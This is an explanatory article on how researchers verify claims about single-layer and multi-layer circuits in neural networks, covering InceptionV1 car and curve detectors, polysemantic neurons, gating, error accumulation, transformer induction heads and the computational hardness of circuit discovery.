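# How to verify claims about multi-layer circuits in neural networks

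## What a circuit claim says, and how a one-layer claim is checked

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of values that training adjusts using examples. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines a trained network's internal parts to work out how it computes its outputs. Many of its results are circuit claims, which are statements that certain parts of a network, joined by certain connections, carry out a certain computation. One such claim is that an image classifier recognises cars by combining a detector for windows with a detector for wheels. A circuit claim can sound right and still be false, so researchers need ways to check it. There is a fairly direct check for claims about one layer of connections, but it becomes unreliable for claims about several layers in a row, and the field has not agreed on a replacement.

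### Neurons, layers and weights

A neuron is a unit that takes in a list of numbers and puts out one number, its activation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice of function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

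$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the activations of earlier neurons, the $w_i$ are the weights and $b$ is the bias. Activity in an earlier neuron pushes the later one up (excites it) if the weight is positive and down (inhibits it) if the weight is negative. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before.

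Networks for images are often convolutional, so the same neuron runs at every position in the picture. The connection between two neurons is then a small grid of weights, such as 5 by 5, one for each relative position. A neuron's receptive field at a given position is the patch of the picture that can affect it there.

Language models mostly use a different design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from this stream and add to it. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. An MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,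 a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

leaving out a rescaling step. The stream at any depth is therefore the initial encoding of the text plus everything that components have added so far, and a late layer can read directly what a much earlier one wrote.

A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel, that a neuron or a direction (a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer) responds to. A circuit is a set of features or components and the weights between them, together with a claim about what they compute. This usage goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which described circuits as subgraphs of the network and argued that people could read algorithms off their weights.

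In a one-layer circuit, a single set of weights connects input features, such as windows and wheels, to an output feature, such as cars. In a multi-layer circuit, the output of one interpreted step is the input to another. The claim about cars becomes multi-layer if it also says that the wheel detector is built from curve detectors. In *Interpretability*, a 2021 text for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Olah suggested establishing such claims one layer at a time, in a "proof by induction". This method depends on establishing each one-layer step correctly.

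### The car detector

The standard example of a single step comes from InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014 that sorts photographs into categories. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in mixed4c, one of its middle layers, that responds to cars. In their account, the neuron's three most important inputs are a window detector, a wheel detector and a car-body detector in the previous layer, mixed4b. The weights from the window detector are positive towards the top of the receptive field, and those from the wheel detector are positive at the bottom.

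A toy version makes the logic visible. All the numbers below are invented, and the receptive field has only two positions.

| Input feature | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Window | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Wheel | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Car body | +0.3 | +0.6 |

The bias is −1.5, and each input is 1 where its feature appears and 0 elsewhere. An ordinary car has windows at the top and wheels and bodywork at the bottom, so the total is 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.3, and the neuron fires. A bicycle has only wheels at the bottom, so its total is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, which the ReLU turns into zero. An overturned car has all the parts, but in the wrong places, so its total is −2.5 and the neuron doesn't fire either. If tall grass hides an ordinary car's wheels, the total is 0.1, which is barely enough for the neuron to fire.

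The reading yields several kinds of predictions, one of which concerns the weights. If the input neuron detects wheels and the output neuron detects cars, the weights between them should be positive only at the bottom, because that is where cars have wheels. Olah makes this argument for the connection from neuron 373 in mixed4b to neuron 447 in mixed4c. The argument has some force because the evidence for the wheel label is separate from the evidence in the weights. A researcher can label the wheel detector by looking at pictures that activate it, without consulting the weights that lead out of it, so the labelling does not force those weights to match the layout of a car.

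The reading also predicts responses to new pictures (the overturned car) and the effect of edits. In the toy version, setting the wheel weight at the bottom to zero should reduce the neuron's activation for an ordinary car from 1.3 to 0.1, which follows from arithmetic. The effect on the whole network's behaviour is harder to predict, and Olah concedes that changes to weights often lack simple effects on behaviour even when one fully understands the part in question. He would also prefer a theory that predicts weights before anyone looks at them. Explaining weights that a researcher has already seen is a weaker test, because the researcher can adjust the explanation to fit them.

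One remedy is to examine all of a neuron's input weights together, without first choosing which input neurons matter. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) took all the weights into a car neuron at each position, treated them as one combined direction in the previous layer, and generated an image that excites that direction. Window-like images appeared above wheel-like ones, without anyone having to pick out a wheel neuron beforehand. The car neuron is not the only one whose weights show a clear pattern. InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to fine texture on one side of the receptive field and smooth texture on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that most weights into one of them fall into two groups, according to which side they excite and which they inhibit.

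Even "one set of weights" is a small simplification here. Many InceptionV1 neurons are in branches where a first convolution reduces the previous layer to a few channels and a second, wider one follows. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of the two convolutions together and read the product, ignoring the ReLU between them.

### What the reading takes for granted

Going from labels and signs to a conclusion about the computation works only under certain conditions.

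- The labels on the inputs are right. Suppose the "wheel detector" really responds to any dark disc. The weights look the same, and the predictions still come true for ordinary photographs of cars. The explanation fails only on a picture that separates discs from wheels, and nothing in the weights tells the researcher to try one.

- Each neuron has one main meaning. A weight is a single number, and it applies to every occasion on which the input neuron is active, whatever made it active.

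- A few large weights account for most of the total. Voss and colleagues usually look at the largest weights and note that a long tail of small ones remains, whose importance they do not know. In the toy version, 300 further inputs with weights of +0.01, all active at once, would add 3.0, more than windows, wheels and bodywork together. If their signs were random, they would mostly cancel and typically shift the total by less than 0.2. Which of these situations holds is a matter for measurement.

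- The inputs resemble those on which the researcher established the labels. A label such as "wheel" summarises responses to photographs of a familiar kind, and it may say little about odd or deliberately altered ones.

The label conditions matter most, because the rest of the analysis still looks sound when a label is wrong. Olah therefore said in a talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that researchers have to understand the neurons correctly before they can interpret the connections between them.

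### How researchers establish what a neuron responds to

The usual first step is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. This is quick, but it can leave several explanations open. In his talk, Olah considers a neuron whose top images all show dog heads. The neuron might detect dog heads, snouts within a wide patch, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads. Because these features occur together, we can't tell from the images which one the neuron detects.

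Feature visualisation helps to separate these hypotheses. An optimisation procedure starts from noise and changes the image step by step to raise the neuron's activation, so everything in the final picture is there because it raised the activation. For Olah's neuron, the procedure produced eyes, a snout and fur arranged roughly as a head, which counts against the snout and fur hypotheses. The forum post *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks* (2021) points out that such images show only what drives a neuron to its maximum, and that weak activations may have a different character. It also cites a 2014 finding that visualisations of random combinations of neurons look about as meaningful as those of single neurons. A legible picture is therefore poor evidence that the network uses that particular neuron as a unit.

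The most thorough published test of what a single neuron detects examined a curve detector in InceptionV1. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) first sampled images from the neuron's whole range of activations, not just the highest. Many of the images that activated it most showed clocks, so it could have been mislabeled as a clock detector. To rule this out, they calculated how much each input contributed to the neuron's value before the ReLU. That value is a sum, so each input contributes its activation times its weight. The contributions came mainly from the curved edges in the images.

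Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups (curve, imperfect curve, curve in an opposing orientation, no curve) without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The groups separated well at high activations, but less cleanly over the full range. The neuron fires in about 11 per cent of cases, mostly weakly, and when the researchers weighted each activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total. They attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that the labeller had missed, and the input shares did show subtle curves in many of those images. This is reasonable, but the blind labels alone leave nearly half of the neuron's output unexplained.

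Clean examples are scarce in photographs, so the same researchers drew curves of every orientation and radius and recorded the neuron's response to each. The best drawings pushed its activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. To test the rival idea that the neuron responds to any shape with the right slant, they also drew angles, and found that the response grew as the corner became rounder. A tuning curve, a method from visual neuroscience, plots activation against one property that the experimenter varies, such as rotation. As an image turns, one neuron's response fades and that of its neighbour in the family rises, as expected if they detect the same thing at different angles. However, barely visible changes in a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the label "curve" describes the neuron's behaviour better for some curves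 than for others.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that tests of this kind cannot rule out that a neuron also responds to a rare second stimulus. The tests also take more work in later layers, because a few lines of code can draw a curve, but showing a dog head from every angle requires a three-dimensional model. Olah said in the talk that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 per cent of the neurons in the early layers.

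### When one neuron has several meanings

Some neurons can't be labelled with a single feature. Neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a common element, such as a shared shape, but found none. Feature visualisation produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as distinct cases. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

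Polysemantic neurons make a single weight ambiguous, as Olah shows with a thought experiment about auditing a network for bias. Suppose an auditor finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, and concludes that the network associates women with nursing. If the "female" neuron also responds to wheels and trees, and the "nurse" neuron also responds to cars and waterfalls, the positive weight between them could reflect that bias, the fact that cars have wheels, or the fact that waterfalls tend to have trees around them. With three meanings on each side, one weight covers nine possible connections, and with five it would cover twenty-five.

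Other neurons make a single weight even harder to interpret. Suppose the "wheel/female/tree" neuron has a weight of +1 into the "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, and another neuron, which responds to women and boats, has a weight of −1 into it (the weights and the response to boats are invented). A picture of a wheel activates only the first neuron, which contributes +1. A picture of a woman activates both, and their contributions cancel. An auditor who read only the first weight would report a bias that this pair of weights does not produce. An auditor could also miss a real bias that is spread across many small weights. Knowing every weight in the layer exactly does not help while the neurons still respond to several unrelated things.

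The leading explanation for why training produces such neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. Suppose each feature is assigned a pair of neurons from a set of four, A to D. There are six possible pairs, so the four neurons can represent six features, and each neuron takes part in three. A neuron in the next layer can still detect the feature AB if it has weights of 1 from A and B and a bias of −1, because it then outputs 1 for AB and 0 for each of the other five features. The code fails when features occur together. If AC and BD are both present, all four neurons are active and the neuron that detects AB fires by mistake. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur at the same time.

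InceptionV1 appears to contain an example of this. It forms a fairly clean car detector in mixed4c, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, instead of keeping a dedicated car neuron. Olah and colleagues infer that the mixing saves neurons, and that later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs because the two seldom appear in the same place in a photograph.

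Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and they cite work from 2024 in which such neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for all its features. For a one-layer reading, the extent of polysemanticity matters more than its cause, and the extent varies a lot. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that clean and polysemantic neurons often share a layer, that the polysemantic share in InceptionV1 grows with depth, and that neurons in the first MLP layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic. The car detector was found where neurons are easier to interpret than in most of the networks people now want to audit. The extent of polysemanticity can be measured automatically, up to a point. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features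 in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a neuron by the similarity among the images that activate it, so the result depends on how similarity is measured.

If features are directions, the one-layer reading works the same way with directions in place of neurons. For a direction $u$ in one layer and $v$ in the next, with $W$ the matrix of weights between them, the weight from one feature to the other is $u W v^{\top}$, and its sign means what it did for neurons. The hard part is finding the right directions. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied it to a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The neuron split mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover feature that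 still responded to both orientations. When she trained further autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many directions at once, the leftover feature shrank and the single-curve features grew. This supports the idea that two features share the neuron. However, the list of features depends partly on the penalty, which the researcher chooses, and Gorton presents her cases as examples, without a systematic test. Each direction's label still needs the same evidence as a neuron's label.

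## What goes wrong when one-layer readings are chained

In 2021, Olah listed three things that "fully reverse engineering" a network could mean. One is the proof by induction. The researcher has a theory of what every neuron does, or every feature if the features are directions. For each neuron, the researcher takes the theories of the previous layer's neurons as given and shows that the weights turn those features into the feature hypothesised for this neuron. Another is a theory that explains every parameter, and the third is the ability to write the weights by hand from the theory alone.

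The inductive criterion is attractive because it would let researchers verify a multi-layer circuit one layer at a time. Take the claim that a network builds wheel detectors from curve detectors and car detectors from wheel detectors. A researcher first establishes that certain neurons detect curves, then shows that the weights leading out of them produce a wheel detector. The researcher can then treat "this neuron detects wheels" as established and check the car step using only the weights that connect wheels, windows and bodywork to cars, without working out how pixels become cars. The work grows with the number of neurons instead of the number of ways they combine, and Olah noted that the same process could verify some kinds of safety claims. He thought researchers had roughly met all three criteria for the curve circuits of InceptionV1, though at that time no one fully understood any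 non-trivial network.

Induction works in mathematics because each step relies on an exact statement from the step before. "This neuron detects wheels" is an approximate statement about typical pictures. The neuron's own formula describes it exactly, and chaining these formulas reproduces the network perfectly, but doing so explains nothing. A useful theory of the neuron has to be simpler than its formula, and whatever the simplification drops is missing from every later step.

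Even a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can make a network hard to explain. In a January 2024 note in Anthropic's online article series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues discussed very simple networks that classify MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Such a network is just a form of regression if it has no hidden layer, but they knew of no mechanistic account of how a network with one hidden layer classifies digits.

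### Gating and cancellation

Consider a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

Read one layer at a time, the input excites both hidden neurons, $h_1$ excites the output and $h_2$ inhibits it. Chaining these readings means multiplying the weights along each path, which gives +1 through $h_1$ and −1 through $h_2$, for a total of zero. This wrongly implies that $x$ has no effect on $y$, which is 0 at $x = 0$, 0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and 1 at $x = 3$. Below $x = 1$, $h_2$ is off, so only the positive path is active and $y$ rises with $x$. Above $x = 1$, both paths are active and further changes through them cancel.

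The signs of the weights alone are even less informative. If the weight from $h_2$ to the output were −2, every weight would keep its sign, but as $x$ increased, $y$ would rise until $x = 1$ and then fall, reaching −1 at $x = 3$.

The general phenomenon is gating, in which a ReLU passes changes on when its total input is positive and blocks them when it is negative. A layer of $n$ such neurons has up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, and the layer acts as a different linear function under each. *Bilinear Decomposition*, a web page about an alternative kind of layer, identifies this as the main obstacle to understanding models from their weights, since you can only learn a ReLU's output by giving it an input. The problem is mild with one layer of weights, because the ReLU comes after the sum and a larger total never lowers the activation. In a chain, ReLUs sit in the middle of the paths, where they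 can block changes from earlier layers.

Voss and colleagues multiply the weights of adjacent layers as if there were no ReLU in between, and call the products expanded weights. Reading them can clarify a circuit. In InceptionV1, for example, neuron 208 in layer mixed3b combines several detectors that distinguish black and white from colour, and its expanded weights show that the combination detects an absence of colour at the centre.

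The same method gives the wrong answer for boundary detectors. Neuron 345 in mixed3b responds to a change between fine and smooth texture in either direction. Its inputs include detectors for each direction, and fine texture on a given side excites one kind and inhibits the other. Neurons two layers back that respond to fine texture have a strong influence on the boundary detector, but the sign of that influence depends on the picture. The excitation and inhibition cancel in the expanded weights, so these neurons appear to have almost no influence.

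Voss and colleagues suggest some ways around this. One is to calculate the largest excitation that one neuron could ever give another. Another is to calculate the gradient (how fast the output changes as the input changes slightly) on a particular picture. A third is to sort the gradients from many pictures into a few typical cases. All three bring inputs back into the analysis. The gradient on one picture describes the network only while the on-off pattern of its neurons stays the same, and a list of typical cases is only as good as the sample of pictures used to make it.

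### Errors that pass from layer to layer

Suppose each one-layer theory keeps 95 per cent of what matters and the losses multiply. After six layers, about 74 per cent is left, since $0.95^6 \approx 0.735$. After 96 layers, the depth of GPT-3, less than 1 per cent is left. To keep 95 per cent over 96 layers, each theory would have to keep about 99.95 per cent.

This is only an illustration, because errors can also cancel, and a later neuron may not depend on the part that a theory gets wrong. In a transformer, the residual stream also lets information bypass the layers in between, and later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, which is called self-repair. But errors can also grow faster than the multiplication suggests. For example, a neuron with an input weight of 1 and a bias of −0.9 has an activation of 0.1 when its true input is 1. If the theory puts the input at 0.95, the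 predicted activation is 0.05, so a 5 per cent error becomes a 50 per cent error in one step. At a true input of 0.5, the same relative error would make no difference, because the neuron is off either way.

The accuracy of the chain therefore depends both on the accuracy of each step and on how sensitive each step is to the particular mistakes made before it. A formal proof needs an explicit bound on that sensitivity. The inductive check as Olah states it omits sensitivity because it takes the previous layer's theories as given. The car step is checked against ideal wheel detectors, but the car neuron receives the output of real ones. Even the curve detector's carefully tested label fitted only part of its output.

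Some direct evidence indicates that the part left out matters. A sparse autoencoder leaves part of each activation vector in a language model unexplained, and researchers can carry this remainder through the circuit as an "error node". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that removing these nodes from the residual stream severely disrupts the model, so the interpretable part of the circuit depends on the unexplained remainder. A newer method rebuilds the model's MLP layers out of interpretable features. According to Barez and colleagues, the rebuilt version can match the original's activations exactly on a given prompt, but under conditions that include correcting the error at every layer, so the match is weak evidence of how good the features are.

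Errors also arise when circuits share neurons. In the discussion of *Rotations in Superposition*, a forum post on building networks that run many small circuits on the same neurons, the error calculations rely on the assumption that no two circuits share more than one neuron. Trained networks aren't guaranteed to meet this condition. One suggestion in the discussion is to use extra neurons to record early on which circuits are active, before noise accumulates over the layers.

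### More paths than weights

Suppose a network has four intermediate layers with 100 features in each, and every feature connects to every feature in the next layer. A path from one input feature to one output feature passes through one feature in each intermediate layer, so there are $100^4 = 10^8$ paths. These paths use only 30,200 weights: 100 out of the input feature, 10,000 between each pair of neighbouring intermediate layers, and 100 into the output feature. A fifth intermediate layer would add 10,000 weights and multiply the number of paths by 100.

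In a linear network, multiplying the layers' matrices in order adds up all the paths without listing them. That sum hides the mechanism, as the boundary detectors show, and with ReLUs between the layers, the matrix product isn't the right sum. Reading only the strongest paths isn't safe either, because a hundred million paths that each contribute 0.00000001 add up to 1.

Often only a few features are active on a given input, which leaves fewer paths to check. If only ten features in each layer are active, the number of paths falls to 10,000, and most of those may be negligible. This makes it more practical to explain one input at a time, but each explanation covers only that input. Another input with different active features may use entirely different paths.

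### What a label leaves out

A one-word label for a neuron leaves out variation in its activation that the next layer still receives. Suppose a wheel detector has an activation of 1.0 for car wheels and 0.4 for bicycle wheels. "Wheel" is a fair label for it. A neuron in the next layer with a weight of 1 on this detector and a bias of −0.5 activates for car wheels but not for bicycle wheels. Someone who knew only the first neuron's label would call the second neuron another wheel detector, and couldn't explain how the network later distinguishes cars from bicycles.

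Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* raises the possibility that networks assign different features to activation vectors with similar directions but different magnitudes. If they do, a label based on strong activations would be wrong for weak ones, and a later layer with a suitable threshold could respond differently to the two. It is unclear how often trained networks do this.

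Labels for individual neurons also miss information in the relation between neurons. Suppose two neurons both carry the label "curve", and on some picture their activations are 1.0 and 0.9. A later neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(10(a - b))$ has an activation of 1, although the labels suggest that its inputs should roughly cancel. For reasons like this, *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a 2021 reply to Olah, doubts that neurons in general have simple explanations. It predicts that many will be complicated messes involving unfamiliar concepts, and that a neuron will often make sense only alongside a group of others. It also counts researchers' existing success with single-meaning neurons as evidence against this pessimism. *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks* also leans towards analysing neurons together, tentatively reasoning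 that the next layer's weights can recombine them into new directions.

A more detailed label ("wheel, more strongly for car wheels, less so at an angle") would fix any one of these cases. But each added detail brings the label closer to the neuron's formula and makes it harder to use in the next step. The researcher also can't tell which details to keep until they have analysed the later layers, but the induction is supposed to finish the earlier layers first.

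### Attention heads that build on one another

In a transformer, even the connections change with the input, because which positions an attention head copies information from depends on the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) works out what this means for reading weights, using small language models that had attention heads but no MLP layers.

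For each position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the residual stream. The match between the query at the current position $i$ and the key at an earlier position $j$ gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then adds a weighted combination of the values to the stream at position $i$. With $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$,

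$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(s_{ij}), \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

In a one-layer model, $x_i$ is just the encoding of the token at position $i$ (leaving aside information about position). The matrices therefore multiply out into two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK (query-key) table gives how strongly each current token attends to each possible earlier token. The OV (output-value) table shows how attending to an earlier token changes the score of each possible next token. Elhage and colleagues read the tables together as a list of skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B, then C". In one, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the score of "nes", as in Knesset.

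The tables also predict mistakes. Suppose a head raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its effect on the next token depends only on the earlier token, "keep", so it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in the weights.

The one-layer reading works best here, because the rows and columns of every table are tokens and nobody has to guess what they mean. Even so, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one OV table has 2.5 billion entries. An entry also doesn't determine how large its effect will be in a given text, because the attention weights sum to 1 and a strong match elsewhere draws attention away from "keep".

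With a second layer, $x_i$ contains the token's encoding plus everything the first-layer heads have added. Those additions can alter a later head's queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition respectively. If the first layer has 12 heads, the stream at each position is a sum of 13 parts, so the score between two positions expands into $13 \times 13 = 169$ terms, compared with one in the one-layer model.

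An induction head, the standard example of composition, continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose the name "Dursley", which the model splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", has occurred once, and the text has just reached "D" again.

1. When the name first occurred, a first-layer head that attends to the previous token copied information about "D" into the stream at the position of "urs".
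2. A second-layer head computes its key at "urs" partly from that information, so the key encodes "the token before this one was D". This is K-composition.
3. At the new "D", the same second-layer head computes a query from the current token. It matches the key at "urs", and the head attends there.
4. The head's OV weights copy the token it attends to, which raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

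If the current token hasn't appeared before, the head attends to the start of the text and does almost nothing. In the expanded score, the term that matters is

$$e_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, W_O^{\mathrm{prev}} W_V^{\mathrm{prev}}\, e_{j-1}$$

where $e$ is a token's encoding and "prev" marks the weights of the previous-token head. The term is large when the token just before position $j$ is the same as the current token.

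Neither head's own table shows this. A researcher who studied only the previous-token head would look at its direct effect on the next token and miss its main use, which is to label positions for another head. The second-layer head's QK table, computed from raw tokens, compares the current token with the token at $j$, but the comparison that matters is with the token at $j-1$. The attention pattern correctly shows that the head attended to "urs", but not how it came to do so. Gradients can make the crucial earlier token seem unimportant, because when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, small changes in the key barely affect it.

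A one-layer model also has no compact alternative to this mechanism. *What One Cannot, Two Can* summarises theoretical work on a closely related task, predicting the next token from what followed the current token earlier in the text. A two-layer transformer can represent the solution efficiently, but a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially large to do so.

To test their account, Elhage and colleagues gave the model sequences of random tokens, repeated three times. Ordinary statistics about language are no help on such sequences, but the heads still attended to the right places. The researchers also checked the weights. If the account is right, the OV matrix should copy tokens and the matrix in the composed score should match identical tokens, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue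 is the scaling factor.) All the induction heads passed this test. The researchers had selected the heads for the size of their K-composition, which does not determine the sign of the eigenvalues, so the test is not circular. They concede that positive eigenvalues show copying only on average, and that such a matrix can still lower the score of some tokens it should copy.

The measurement of composition was itself faulty. It was meant to compare the size of the product of two heads' matrices with the sizes of the separate matrices, but a software bug made it compute something else, which happened to respond strongly to the induction pattern and filter out other kinds of composition. The researchers therefore concluded that only one first-layer head composed significantly with the second layer. The corrected figures still show composition with the previous-token head, but two of the induction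 heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The mechanism they described is still present, but it does not fully account for composition in that model. Other researchers later examined induction heads more rigorously with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that a hypothesis treats as equivalent.

V-composition brings back the problem of counting paths. When one head moves information that another has already moved, the pair acts like a "virtual" head. A model with 10 layers of 12 heads has 120 heads, 6,480 pairs from different layers and 207,360 chains of three. These combinations might matter together even if each is unimportant alone, so Elhage and colleagues measured their joint effect. They recorded the attention patterns, then ran the model repeatedly with those patterns held fixed, allowing information to pass through no heads, then at most one, then at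 most two. The change in prediction error between runs gives the joint contribution of all paths of a given length. Virtual heads contributed little in their two-layer model, though the researchers suspected that they matter more in larger models. The method shows whether the neglected paths matter as a group, but not what any of them does.

The method also relies on these small models being linear once their attention patterns are fixed. MLP layers break this linearity because their nonlinear functions remain even when the attention patterns are fixed. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method could account for less than a third of the parameters. In a full-sized model, gating and head composition occur together.

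### How hard it is to find a circuit

Instead of reading the weights, one could have a computer search for the parts that matter. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how hard such searches are in principle. They treated a circuit as a subset of the neurons in a multi-layer perceptron and formalized common requests as computational problems.

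The number of candidates is one sign of the difficulty. A network of 100 neurons contains about 17 trillion subsets of ten neurons. That alone doesn't make a problem hard, since clever algorithms often avoid trying every option. But if a problem is NP-hard, no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless the widely held conjecture that P differs from NP is false. Polynomial time means that the running time grows only as a power of the size of the problem.

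| What the search should return | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that reproduces the output by itself | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (harder still) |
| A limited number of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A limited number of neurons that produce a target output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A limited set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
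| A sufficient circuit of any size, plus one neuron whose removal breaks it | Polynomial time | Open |
| Neurons that are active above a threshold on one set of inputs and below it on another | Polynomial time | Open |

Adolfi and colleagues show that several standard kinds of approximation algorithm also fail on the searches for the smallest sufficient circuit and for the smallest set of neurons to remove or patch. These searches remain hard even when the network's depth and several other properties are small, so this difficulty is separate from the problem with chained readings, which gets worse with depth.

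A sufficient circuit is easy to find if only one of its neurons has to be necessary. Adolfi and colleagues call this a quasi-minimal circuit. Suppose we remove neurons from a network one by one, in any order. The full network gives the right output, and we can assume that the emptied network doesn't, so at some point a single removal must break the behaviour. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal because it needs the removed neuron, but it may also contain any number of neurons that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular discovery methods, which drop one component at a time if the effect is small, are well suited to finding circuits of this kind. They think this helps to explain why published circuits often contain superfluous parts and fail outside the data on which researchers found them. That is plausible, but a theorem about worst cases can't show what caused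 any particular failure.

Finding a circuit and checking one are also different problems. If someone proposes a circuit for one known input, anyone can quickly run it and compare its output with the network's. Finding a small circuit, or showing that no smaller one exists, takes much more computation. For a claim about all possible inputs, even the check takes a lot of computation. An input of 100 bits has about $10^{30}$ possible values, and testing a sample of them doesn't show that the claim holds for the rest.

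Worst-case hardness means that no fast algorithm works on every network, but one may still work on the networks people train. Programs for Boolean satisfiability, an NP-complete problem, solve many practical instances well, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest converting some circuit searches into that form. They accept that trained networks might have internal structure that helps, but think the evidence so far is against it, citing the mixed record of existing search methods. That record is weak evidence, because a method can fail for reasons unrelated to the hardness of the problem. Some searches also become manageable when a particular quantity is small. For example, checking whether a behaviour survives the removal of any few neurons from a chosen set is feasible if that set is small, however large the rest of the network is.

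## Reading and rebuilding a whole circuit from its weights

When researchers only read weights, they can carry a mistake about one layer into the next without noticing. One way to catch such mistakes is to state the algorithm the circuit seems to implement, write weights that carry it out, and compare the result with the original. Each rebuilt step receives the output of the rebuilt steps before it, rather than the ideal features that a one-layer reading assumes, so errors that grow along the chain may become visible. Olah's team did this with the curve detectors of InceptionV1.

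### How InceptionV1 assembles a curve

The curve detectors are a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, the network's fifth layer. Each responds most to curves in one orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels, and together they cover every orientation. *Curve Detectors* explains that researchers widely agree that the first layer of such networks often contains edge detectors but disagree about more complex features, and that a curve is only a modest step beyond an edge. In 2018, Olah started working out from the weights how InceptionV1 builds its neurons, and his colleague Nick Cammarata later extended the work to larger and deeper circuits. The curve circuit has roughly 50,000 parameters.

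The curve circuit starts from edges. Later layers combine edges into lines and simple "early" curve detectors, and mixed3b combines those into full curve detectors. The last step is the easiest to read. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a full one. Olah and colleagues found that when the two have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The full detector therefore activates when there is a short piece of curve with the right orientation at each point along the arc. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the full detector.

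An invented rule captures the idea. Let $\theta$ be the orientation of the full detector, $\varphi$ the orientation of an early detector, $p$ a position in the grid and $C_\theta$ the positions that the curve passes through. Then set

$$w_\theta(\varphi, p) = \begin{cases} \cos(\varphi - \theta) & \text{if } p \in C_\theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The weight is +1 for matching orientations, 0 for orientations at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose the arc covers five positions and the bias is −3. A matching curve gives a total of 5 − 3 = 2, and the neuron fires. A curve turned by 60 degrees might cross only two of the positions and contribute 0.5 at each, for a total of 1 − 3 = −2, so the neuron stays off. Changing $\theta$ gives the weights of every other detector in the family, so a few lines of code can generate the weights for all ten.

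The real weights also include a long tail of smaller connections. Olah and colleagues did not understand what these connections do, but found no sign among them of a second cause of firing.

### A version written from scratch

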